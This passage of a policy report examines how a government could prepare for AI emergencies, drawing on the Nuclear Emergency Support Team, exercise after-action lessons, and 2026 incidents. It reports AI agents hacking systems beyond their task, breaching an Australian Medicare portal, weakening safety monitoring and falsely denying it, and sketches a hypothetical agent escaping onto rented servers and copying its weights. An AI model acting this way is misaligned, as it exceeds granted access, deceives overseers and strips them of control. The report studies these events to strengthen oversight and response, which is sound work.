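An OPM spokesperson said that staff had published the draft by mistake, but that it reflected the president's order. OPM may have met its October deadline, which only required it to begin. But in December it was still working with ethics officials on the conflict rules, so the reserve probably couldn't have sent anyone to an emergency. If OPM started investigating new recruits for top secret clearances that month, the first investigations would probably finish around June 2027, a year after the order.

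In the example, the ban on advising about one's own employer covers advice about developer A but not about its rival B. Who joins the reserve, and how quickly, also depends on whether applicants must already hold a clearance or only qualify for one. If they must already hold one, OPM could fill the reserve quickly with people from defense contractors and research centers, but it would miss most of the people who have trained a frontier model.

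Under the draft, the experts would advise leaders. The Commerce Secretary could have used such advice in June. Testing a model takes more people and practice than advising does.

### From the call to the first useful work

Suppose officials learn on Monday morning that a new model is speeding up its developer's research tenfold. The reserve's managers search their list for evaluators and people who have run large AI experiments, and rule out anyone with a stake in the developer or its rivals. By evening they have reached 12 people, and employers have agreed to release eight. The eight travel on Tuesday. On Wednesday they pick up the badges and computers they used at the last exercise, and officials brief them. Two will read the research logs, four will run tests, one will look after the machines, and one will write up the findings for the official who must decide how to respond. If the developer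 has given them access, they can start on Thursday.

The table compares this with a government that has prepared nothing. The times for clearances, hiring and setting up accounts follow the study's estimates, and the others are assumptions.

| Step | Unprepared, classified work | Unprepared, unclassified work | Prepared reservist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find suitable people | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | Hours |
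| Get the employer's consent and check for conflicts | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |
| Appoint them | 2 weeks to 6 months | 2 weeks to 6 months | Done |
| Clear them | 6 months to over a year | Not needed | Done |
| Issue badges, computers and accounts | A few weeks | A few weeks | Already tested |
| Train, brief and assign roles | 1 week | 1 week | 1 day |
| First useful work | After 6 to 7 months at best | After about 6 weeks at best | After 3 or 4 days |

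Some steps overlap, so each total is shorter than the sum of its steps. The earlier example of an eight-week warning allowed two weeks for calling in prepared experts. That is a safer figure for planning because some employers will hesitate, and it would still leave the prepared team six weeks for testing. The team doing unclassified work would have about two weeks, and the classified team would arrive months too late.

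Reserve members need clear roles nearly as much as they need clearances. Former officials told O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge, because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. The study suggests two joint exercises a year, perhaps alongside big AI conferences that many members would attend anyway. The government's nuclear response teams, which draw on laboratory staff, also train together in advance.

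### Foreign experts, pay and reluctant employers

The middle column of the table suggests that the government could use a second, unclassified group of reservists for tests of AI research, which seldom involve state secrets. These reservists would still need some vetting, because they would see a company's code and methods.

An unclassified group could also include foreign nationals, who can't get a full clearance but earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022. One Schedule A exception lets agencies hire non-citizens when they can't find a qualified citizen. O'Brien and colleagues left foreign experts out of their study, and the draft website would exclude them from the reserve. There is a clear reason to exclude them from weapons-related work, but if the emergency were a speedup in AI research, the same rule would turn away many of the people best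 able to understand it.

Pay is a smaller obstacle for a reserve than for permanent jobs. Top researchers at frontier companies can earn millions of dollars a year, far above the federal pay limit, but a special government employee can keep a company salary. For academics and nonprofit staff, the government's pay could be welcome extra income. Unpaid service would be cheaper, but strict rules apply to it too. "It has been tried, and it has been difficult," Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told The Washington Sun.

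Employers are a bigger obstacle. When one company's model proves dangerous, its rivals will want their safety staff to check their own models for the same problem. A university may hesitate to let several professors leave in the middle of a term. O'Brien and colleagues want reservists to have the kind of job protection that military reservists have. This would stop employers from firing people who leave to serve, but many would still feel they should stay at work.

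A reserve needs many more members than it expects to use. Suppose 60% of members have no conflict of interest in a given emergency, employers release 70% of those, and 90% of the people released can travel immediately. Only about 38% of members (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9) would then be available, so a government that wants 20 experts needs about 53 on its list. It needs a longer list if the emergency makes many employers refuse at the same time. Recruiting only a few people from each employer would reduce the number of experts lost to each refusal.

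### Volunteers, permanent staff and the Tech Force

O'Brien and colleagues give four reasons for relying partly on outsiders. The first is that hiring hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive and would break federal pay limits. The pay limits are a real problem, but the overall cost looks manageable, since IFP's plan for a much larger CAISI would cost $84 million a year. The second reason is that the government could call on different skills as threats change, and the third is that outsiders it has prepared can start sooner than new permanent staff. The fourth and strongest reason is that AI changes so fast that someone who left a frontier company two years ago may not know how its current models work.

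But volunteers can't do much of the work that comes before they are called up. Permanent staff have to notice the warning, negotiate access to the model, keep the test computers running and judge whether the experts' advice makes sense. Wolfram also quotes Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, who told The Washington Sun that outside advisers alone would be only a "band aid". Her criticism is fair, given that CISA alone has lost more than 1,000 employees. A reserve could help a team of 100 do the work of 150 for two months, but a permanent team of five would probably spend most of the emergency looking after the volunteers.

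The government's other big recruiting effort, the US Tech Force, hires people to work inside agencies for two years. It had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November 2026 (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), so OPM can recruit many technical staff when it has months to do so. The program also has a Pentagon branch, which was announced in OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* as a search for exceptional software engineers. Few such engineers are likely to have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but some could keep the test computers running or build secure connections to AI developers.

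OPM's record with the Tech Force also raises doubts about how it would run the reserve. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* points out that OPM's role in the program is already complicated, because it shares the work with the White House budget office and the agency that manages federal purchasing. OPM lists several more White House offices among the program's leaders. That many offices can agree on a hiring campaign over several months, but they shouldn't all have to approve calling up experts in an emergency.

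The other doubt concerns conflicts of interest. In August, *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor's potential financial conflicts of interest*, from the watchdog group CREW, asked OPM's inspector general to look into Kupor's stake in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner. The complaint doesn't prove that he did anything wrong. But reservists from rival companies would have to trust OPM with details of their own shares, so it would help if an ethics office outside OPM checked the reserve's conflict lists.

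The Tech Force could eventually supply the reserve with members. Its first engineers should finish their two years around 2028, and many will presumably go to technology companies. Those with clearances would already know how an agency works, and the reserve could sign them up before they leave. It would need to call them to exercises regularly, partly because a contractor's clearance can lapse after two years without access to classified information.

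## The Nuclear Emergency Support Team as a working standby force

The US government already has a group of scientists it can send to an emergency within hours. Many members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) have ordinary jobs at the nuclear weapons laboratories and step away from them to respond when there is a nuclear accident or someone threatens to set off a bomb. NEST belongs to NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. It is more than 50 years old, while the planned reserve of AI experts has not yet deployed anyone.

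### From a ransom letter to a permanent team

In May 1974, the FBI received a letter threatening to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the writer got $200,000. William Chambers, a physicist at Los Alamos, had to put together a search team from scratch. According to the National Security Archive's *Mighty Derringer* (2012), which presents declassified documents on NEST, the scientists and their equipment got only as far as an air base in upstate New York. The crisis ended because no one came to collect the fake ransom money.

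The threat was a hoax. So was a demand for a million dollars in Orlando, which Hruby (2024), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)*, also counts among the team's origins. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons program, had seen how slowly it would respond to a real bomb. In November 1974 it gave its Nevada office the job of searching for stolen weapons and responding to bomb threats, and the office set up NEST.

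The early team was thorough but slow. Its planners expected extortionists to allow several days for negotiation, as the Energy Department's emergency response director later explained to Congress (Gordon-Hagerty, in *Statement of Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty*). They did not think it credible that a terrorist would set off a bomb without warning.

Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, found that NEST evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents in those years and deployed for only about a dozen of them, roughly one every two years. By 1996 it could send 600 people and 150 tons of equipment, but its largest real deployment had involved 45 people.

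### Size, budget and readiness

The Nuclear Emergency Support Team had about 950 scientists, engineers and technicians and a 2005 budget of about $90 million, according to *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 305 people now serve in regional teams that act as first responders, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024). A standard regional team has eight members and can be ready to leave within two hours of a call during working hours, or four hours at other times.

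NEST's budget for 2026 is $268 million, more than three times what IFP thinks CAISI needs. In its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $321 million for 2027, partly to catch up on training that NEST postponed in 2026, when its budget fell by about 5%. The department does not expect NEST to regain full readiness until around spring 2027, which shows that even an old, well-funded force can lose some of its readiness within a year.

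The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026) gives one official, the NEST Director, the power to put the team on alert and deploy it. In an emergency, the director can depart from the department's rules immediately but must explain why in writing within 24 hours. Private contractors run the laboratories for the government, so the department writes their NEST duties into their contracts. The contractors must train their responders, make sure they have the right clearances, and be reachable at all hours.

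### A deployment, step by step

If a letter claimed that there was a nuclear bomb in Chicago, the FBI would lead the response, as it does for any nuclear threat inside the United States. The State Department leads the response to threats abroad, and NEST provides scientific support.

Specialists first judge whether the threat is credible. They check whether the writer seems to understand how a bomb works, and they study the language for signs of who the writer is and how serious they are. When someone stole uranium from a General Electric plant in 1979 and demanded money, NEST had a psycholinguist from Syracuse University analyze the letter. Many cases end at this stage, before NEST deploys anyone.

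If the threat looks real, the NEST Director orders a deployment. A small group of scientific advisers goes first as part of an FBI-led team, along with a senior Energy Department official who coordinates with the FBI (NNSA). The nearest regional team can often drive, and in 2006 GAO reported that such teams were expected to arrive within four to six hours. More specialized search teams fly in from bases in Nevada and Maryland.

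Searchers carry backpack radiation detectors that alert them silently through an earphone. Detectors on vehicles and helicopters cover more ground but are less precise. Scientists at the laboratories examine the readings over a secure link. If there are too few searchers, they can teach up to 16 police officers or firefighters the basics in under an hour.

Searching a city for a nuclear device is hard because cities are full of harmless radiation sources, such as granite statues and hospital isotopes. One aerial survey of New York found more than 80 places that needed a closer look. A well-shielded device might not show up, so a search without good intelligence may take longer than the time available.

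Once the searchers find a device, weapons scientists join FBI and military bomb disposal experts at the site. They X-ray the device, compare it with a database of weapon designs and choose a way to disable it. They then clear any booby traps and separate the explosives from the nuclear material, so that others can take the device apart in a tunnel at the Nevada Test Site. If it is too dangerous to move, they may have to destroy it in place, inside a nylon tent filled with thick foam to limit the spread of radioactive material.

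NEST now also trains regional FBI teams to secure and disable devices themselves, which saves the time that specialists would spend traveling.

### Mighty Derringer and Mirage Gold

In December 1986, NEST and other agencies rehearsed nearly all of this in an exercise called Mighty Derringer. In the scenario, terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices and hidden one in a fictional neighboring country and the other in Indianapolis. Delta Force captured the first device, and NEST helped disable it.

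More than 400 people took part in the Indianapolis half. Chambers, who had assembled the Boston team, ran that site and wrote an early assessment (Chambers (1986), in *"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS*). The players disabled the second device too, sooner than the organizers had expected. The organizers simulated an explosion anyway, with 20 square blocks of the city destroyed, so that the agencies could practice dealing with the aftermath.

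Many of the problems arose where one group depended on another:

- Secure fax machines were so slow that a backlog of intelligence built up between the two sites.
- Search teams detected the stand-in for the bomb but failed to confirm it on later passes, because of a misunderstanding about when the organizers would remove it.
- The procedures for pulling out the FBI's assault team and letting the bomb experts in were unclear.
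- Livermore's emergency response manager reported that the threat assessment began well but was "soon overrun by other parts of the NEST" (Nelson, in *"Quick Look" Report*).
- Two deployments at once put great stress on NEST's people and equipment (Duncan, in *Mighty Derringer Report*).

A Navy bomb disposal expert added that the operation had too many people and that players were too ready to believe inconclusive intelligence.

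After the explosion, the White House's National Security Council also unexpectedly changed who was in charge. The handover went smoothly, but Chambers attributed this "more to good will than good policy and procedure". The administration's dispute with Anthropic showed that an AI response could not count on the same goodwill.

The other famous exercise, Mirage Gold, took place in New Orleans in October 1994. Hundreds of scientists searched the city, some with detectors hidden in briefcases, and took three days to find a simulated weapon on a nearby naval base, according to Time's *Nuclear Ninjas*. The official report was positive, but Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official responsible for NEST, questioned the integrity and credibility of the exercise and the team's leadership. He asked for a full review, and a former Livermore official led it, covering topics including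 readiness, training and who had the authority to deploy the team.

NEST did become faster, but probably not mainly because of the exercises. Officials had recognized by 1992 that a terrorist might not give them days to search. During the 1990s the department formed a smaller quick-reaction unit out of NEST (Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Elite Unit Marks 20 Year Anniversary*). After September 11, 2001, it trained and equipped teams at eight more sites to search for devices. GAO still found in 2006 that some essential equipment and teams existed only at the two main bases, one of which had no fence around its building. GAO recommended protecting or dispersing them, and has since closed that recommendation as implemented.

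### Where AI emergencies are similar

Nuclear and AI emergencies are both rare, so a team could go years without a real one. In April 1986, eight months before the Mighty Derringer exercise, an intelligence estimate put the probability of nuclear terrorism at "low to very low". Unredacted's *Twenty square blocks of downtown Indianapolis are destroyed in the Mighty Derringer* (2012) guesses that the agencies held the exercise because the worst case was bad enough to justify it.

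NEST stays in practice mainly by doing routine work. In 2005 its teams carried out about 30 searches, most of them at public events such as the Super Bowl, and they worked at major events throughout the summer of 2026, as NNSA's *NEST* (2026) describes. The equivalent for an AI team is testing every new frontier model, even when no one is worried about it.

NEST's way of sorting threats is probably the most useful part of it to copy. A few specialists can dismiss a hoax from their desks, so hundreds of others don't have to travel. Officials lacked a comparison with other models before the June 2026 order. A similar group for AI, with a few people on duty and standing access to the leading models, could have made that comparison.

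An AI equivalent of NEST would often have a harder job. A bomb threat is usually either real or a hoax, but a report about an AI model may describe a real ability whose importance is open to dispute. Experts can disagree about bomb threats too. In the Mighty Derringer exercise, Livermore and Los Alamos differed over whether the threat was technically credible.

Nuclear and AI experts are both scarce, so two deployments close together could strain an AI emergency team as they did the nuclear team in 1986. Competing AI developers often reach similar abilities within months of each other, so two companies could have the same kind of emergency at nearly the same time, and a team large enough for only one would have to choose between them.

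The government controls nuclear weapons secrets and can clear a scientist to see them, but an AI developer owns its training code and research logs, and a security clearance gives no right to see those. An AI team therefore needs access agreements as well as clearances.

### Where they differ

The biggest difference between the Nuclear Emergency Support Team and a similar team for AI is who employs the experts. The Energy Department can write emergency duties into the laboratories' contracts because the laboratories work mainly for the government. The government could put similar duties into its contracts to buy AI services, but the responders would then come from the companies that an AI team would have to investigate. They could own shares in those companies, whereas weapons scientists have no financial stake in a terrorist's bomb.

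NEST is also only partly a volunteer force. Its weapons scientists have other jobs, but in 2006 GAO described its specialized search and disabling teams as full-time professionals. An AI reserve modeled only on the scientists would lack these full-time teams, which were ready to fly within four hours.

Nuclear physics changes little, so the same basic methods work for decades. According to Hruby, the helicopter measurements that NEST made after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 used techniques with roots in the Manhattan Project. But AI tests can become useless within a year, as Anthropic found when Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's automated tests. An AI team would have to spend much more of its time than NEST does revising its methods, and postponing a year's training would harm it more.

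A bomb is also a single object that people can find, seize and take apart. Officials don't need to search for a dangerous model that exists only in its developer's data center, but if its weights are stolen, no detector can find the copies. NEST is therefore a better guide to assessing an AI danger than to containing it.

NEST also doesn't have to persuade anyone that a terrorist's bomb should be disabled. A model may be worth billions of dollars to a company that believes it is safe, so an AI team would need evidence that could withstand a court challenge. Gathering that evidence takes longer than X-raying a bomb, but the team may also have more time. If a speedup in AI research leaves eight weeks for a response, arriving in two days instead of two hours makes little difference. An AI team could do without most of NEST's aircraft and round-the-clock travel arrangements, though it would need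 to move faster if AI agents were already attacking outside networks.

### What a government could copy

Several of NEST's arrangements could work for AI with some changes.

| NEST arrangement | Version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One director can alert and deploy the team | A named official can call up testers without asking several agencies | The official would control the testers but not the model |
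| Laboratory contracts include emergency duties | The same duties for national laboratories and research centers that test AI | Few of their staff have trained a frontier model |
| The director can set rules aside and explain within 24 hours | Quick approval of accounts, purchases and data transfers | Conflict-of-interest laws would still apply |
| Contractors can ask the government to cover unusually hazardous or nuclear risks | Similar cover for organizations that lend testers | A leaked model may not qualify, and the losses could be huge |
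| The team can set up a temporary secret workspace at the scene | A secure room at the developer's data center | NEST's power applies to nuclear emergencies, so the developer would have to agree |
| Members keep working through a government shutdown where possible | The same protection for CAISI's emergency staff | CAISI would first have to define which staff are essential |

Most of these need little money. The first three mainly require writing rules and contracts. The Energy Department could start with its own laboratories, because their staff already test AI models for nuclear risks.

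The government could also save time in an AI emergency by preparing people who are already close to it, as it does by training regional FBI teams. The closest are the outside evaluators who already work inside AI companies, such as METR's team at Anthropic. Officials could agree with them in advance on what to check first and how to report it, and so have some findings before the government's own testers arrive. Unlike an FBI team, which can seize a bomb, METR's evaluators can only report what Anthropic lets them see.

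## Playbooks, exercises and the 2026 incidents with AI agents

Members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team know before an emergency who will call them and who will give the orders. A playbook settles the same questions for a whole government. A government without such arrangements can lose days, as Australia did in September 2026. OpenAI emailed an Australian agency to report that one of the company's AI agents had broken into a government website, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

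### What a usable playbook contains

A playbook should first specify who may declare an emergency. The duty officer who takes the first call should be able to declare a provisional one at any hour, because waking a dozen people for nothing does little harm. The declaration would lapse unless a more senior official confirmed it within a day. This time limit makes the power harder to abuse.

A playbook might also require that the lead official, the model testers and the cyber defenders be told within an hour, and affected organizations and allied governments within 12 hours. Company employees also need a way to raise the alarm. In the scenario of a tenfold speedup by Wasil and colleagues, some employees fear the new model but don't know whom to contact. CSET recommends a secure line for whistleblowers at a body such as CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security.

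Each step on the ladder needs one named decision-maker and a deputy. For example, CAISI's director might decide when to request a developer's logs and a White House official might decide when to restrict a release, while only the president could halt a training run. If a playbook only lists agencies that should coordinate, they may spend the first hours arguing about who is in charge.

Lawyers can draft the orders in advance and leave blanks for the names of the company and the model. They should prepare at least an order to preserve records and an order to restrict a model. The restriction order should include exemptions for trusted users and conditions for lifting it, both of which were missing from the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each draft should also cite a second law where one exists, in case the first has lapsed or a court rejects it.

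A government's list of emergency contacts should include cloud companies as well as AI developers. Officials would probably remember the developers but could more easily forget the cloud companies, from which an escaped agent could rent or steal the computers it needs to run on. Someone should call every number on the list a few times a year.

Finally, officials can write most of the first public statement beforehand. It should tell people what has happened, what they should do and when they will hear more. It should not say that the situation is under control until officials have confirmed it.

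### The first day after an agent escapes

Suppose a developer calls the government's hotline at 2 a.m. on a Saturday to report that one of its internal research agents has used stolen passwords to rent servers from a cloud company. The agent has been running there for about nine hours, outside the developer's monitoring, and the developer doesn't know whether it has copied its own weights. The table shows how a government with a playbook might respond.

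| Time after the call | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Ask a fixed list of questions: which model it is, whether it is still running, and what passwords, money and network access it has | Duty officer |
| 1 hour | Declare a provisional emergency; call the lead official, CAISI, CISA and the FBI | Duty officer |
| 2 hours | Freeze all the agent's known accounts at the same moment and keep copies of the disks | Cloud company, at the FBI's request |
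| 3 hours | Cancel every password the agent could have seen; pause other copies of the model | Developer |
| 6 hours | Read the logs and check network records for large outgoing transfers | CAISI and engineers from both companies |
| 8 hours | Decide whether the weights have probably left | Lead official |
| 12 hours | Warn affected organizations and publish a first statement | CISA and the lead official |
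| 24 hours | Confirm the emergency or let it lapse; set conditions for restarting the model | Lead official |

The cloud company freezes all the accounts at once because an agent that loses one might move to another. It keeps the disks because investigators need to know what the agent did.

The most important decision comes at eight hours. A fast connection can transfer even a trillion-parameter model in under half an hour, so an agent with nine hours had plenty of time to copy itself. If the network records show no large transfer, officials can probably treat the incident as contained. Otherwise, they have to warn every large cloud company and allied governments the same morning.

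The testers should rely more on the cloud company's records than on the developer's logs or the agent's account. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

This first day mostly requires phone numbers, prior authority and a few engineers on call. Little of it requires new laboratories or supercomputers, so it is among the cheapest kinds of standby capacity. But the plan starts with a call from the developer, so it can't begin until the developer notices the escape.

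### AI exercises since 2024

CISA held its two AI tabletop exercises in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The first, a four-hour exercise on June 13, involved more than 50 experts, MeriTalk reported. It was meant to show how AI security incidents differ from ordinary cyber incidents and where government and companies could share information.

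The second exercise, in September, simulated a cyber incident affecting an AI system in the financial sector. According to Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, the participants who tested the draft playbook included AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that already used AI.

CISA counted about 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad at the two exercises. It published the finished playbook in January 2025. The playbook describes its information-sharing procedures as voluntary (CISA, 2025). It also explains what CISA may do with the reports it receives, which should make companies less nervous about sending them.

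The exercises improved the exchange of information about security incidents, which is one part of a response. The resulting playbook doesn't authorize anyone to declare an emergency or restrict a model, and it doesn't cover a dangerous speedup in AI research.

Think tanks have rehearsed cases closer to that one. AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which automated research gets beyond human control. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, players acting as senior American officials faced cyberattacks by AI agents and had to choose a response before they knew whether a foreign state, criminals or the AI itself was responsible.

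Such exercises help find decisions no one has thought about. They can't show whether a real duty officer would answer the phone at 2 a.m. or a cloud company would freeze an account on request. To learn that, a government has to hold unannounced drills with the people and companies it would depend on.

### Crimson Contagion and the repairs that came too late

An exercise can also reveal the right problems but lead to little change. In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, a new bird flu virus spread from person to person around the world. The planners expected it to make 110 million Americans ill, HuffPost reported.

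HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious confusion over roles. A presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response but gave it no way to direct other departments, and the pandemic plans did not set out how the government would organize itself under HHS. Both HHS and the Department of Homeland Security sent briefings to the National Security Council, and participants could not tell which were official. Some parts of HHS also gave hospitals and companies inconsistent or inaccurate guidance.

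The exercise also exposed shortages of money and supplies. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion in new money immediately, and it had no fund large enough. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and the report predicted that other countries would buy up supplies while Washington waited for funding. Federal officials were unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act to get more supplies.

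HHS finished the report in January 2020, the same month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. By then the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons, according to a New York Times investigation that HuffPost summarized. In March, the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. President Trump signed $8.3 billion in emergency funding into law on March 6, more than six weeks after the first confirmed case. Hospitals ran short of masks that spring.

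No one can build a mask industry in five months, so it would be unfair to blame officials for every shortage. But they could have settled who was in charge within weeks, at almost no cost. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) compared the findings of earlier exercises with the COVID-19 response and found that preparedness could still be strengthened.

The organizers of an AI exercise should assign each problem they find to a named official, with a deadline, and test the repair in the next exercise. They should separate cheap repairs from expensive ones, because an agency can correct a contact list or a draft order the following week but may have to wait for the next budget to pay for more testers or a secure site.

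### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

The 2026 incidents with AI agents tested companies and governments without warning. In the best known, the July breakout of OpenAI's models, an agent hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). OpenAI then searched its records of earlier training and tests for similar behavior.

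On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a process for reporting safety problems inside the company (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Another four cases followed on October 16 and involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). That brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June.

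These numbers show that a leading developer could overlook serious incidents for months. A government that relies on developers for its first warning could therefore lose most of its response time before it learns of an emergency. The numbers aren't evidence that OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies' agents, because a company that searches its old records will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

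### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Australian case to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

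Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government gave to parliament, to reconstruct what followed. The delay had three parts.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet documented the breach | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days |
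| The news travels to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked this inbox once a day and opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its cybersecurity team started to verify the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the same day. The prime minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator did not hear until about four days later.

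Each step would have been reasonable for an ordinary bug report. The agency apparently had no rule that a report from an AI company about its own agent should go straight to more senior officials. OpenAI also had a much better channel than the inbox. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

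OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. Marles said an official review had found Australia's cyber defenses very good.

That assessment looks generous to Services Australia. In 2024, the national audit office, ANAO, judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (Australian Computer Society's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024)). The agency agreed to all ten of ANAO's recommendations to it. After the breach, the government ordered an urgent review of outdated computer systems across its departments (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026)).

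### What Australia proposed

The prime minister's department, PM&C, led the official review. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review covered AI companies' duties and the government's own roles and routes for escalating a warning. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the findings, citing national security.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes Australia's plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to quickly report cyber incidents to the government. The AI Safety Institute would do the checks. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

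None of this is law yet. The published recommendations create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out, although Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented it as settled policy. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

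If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the middle stage would have shrunk from 29 days to three, but the whole delay would have fallen only from 92 days to 66. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had documented what happened, so Australia would gain more from requiring developers to monitor their agents while they run.

The proposed offense might encourage such monitoring, since a court would probably count it among the reasonable steps. But it could also discourage companies from searching old records the way OpenAI did, if the findings could be used against them. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by offering lighter penalties to companies that promptly report what they find.

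### Reporting is not response

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reports but that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. New York's law, however, does not take effect until January 2027. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours.

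California's law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because it treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have reported to a Californian office, which would then have needed a reason to warn the Australian government and a contact there.

The second part still appears true of public plans in early December 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal procedures for responding to AI incidents, but neither of the June 2026 directives publicly sets out any. Even if the classified annex to NSPM-11 contains some, developers, cloud companies and state governments can't rehearse procedures they haven't seen.

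A government without a plan can waste even a useful report. OpenAI emailed Services Australia a description of the flaw and offered a briefing with supporting evidence, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 12 days later.

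## Entering a data center or halting research

In late 2026, the US government reportedly got leading AI companies to stop a line of cryptography research without publishing an order. Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. The request belongs on the fifth rung of the ladder, restricting internal use.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical flaws in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and both told the government. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Google had made similar but more limited progress.

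On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. A day later, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the report (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not announce a pause in the joint statement they published on December 5. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first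 half of 2027.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei had found it unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement is compatible with either account, since strict enough safeguards on a company's internal models would amount to a pause.

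No one has said publicly which work stopped, what would end the pause, whether the NSA threatened any penalty or whether anyone checked. The NSA is also considering lasting rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

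The episode somewhat supports the case for standby capacity. The NSA already had code-breakers, clearances and secret facilities, and by December 2 it had issued a public warning and instructions for replacing vulnerable encryption. No agency has a comparable staff for judging automated AI research. But the episode is weak evidence about enforcement, because the companies had reported the problem themselves.

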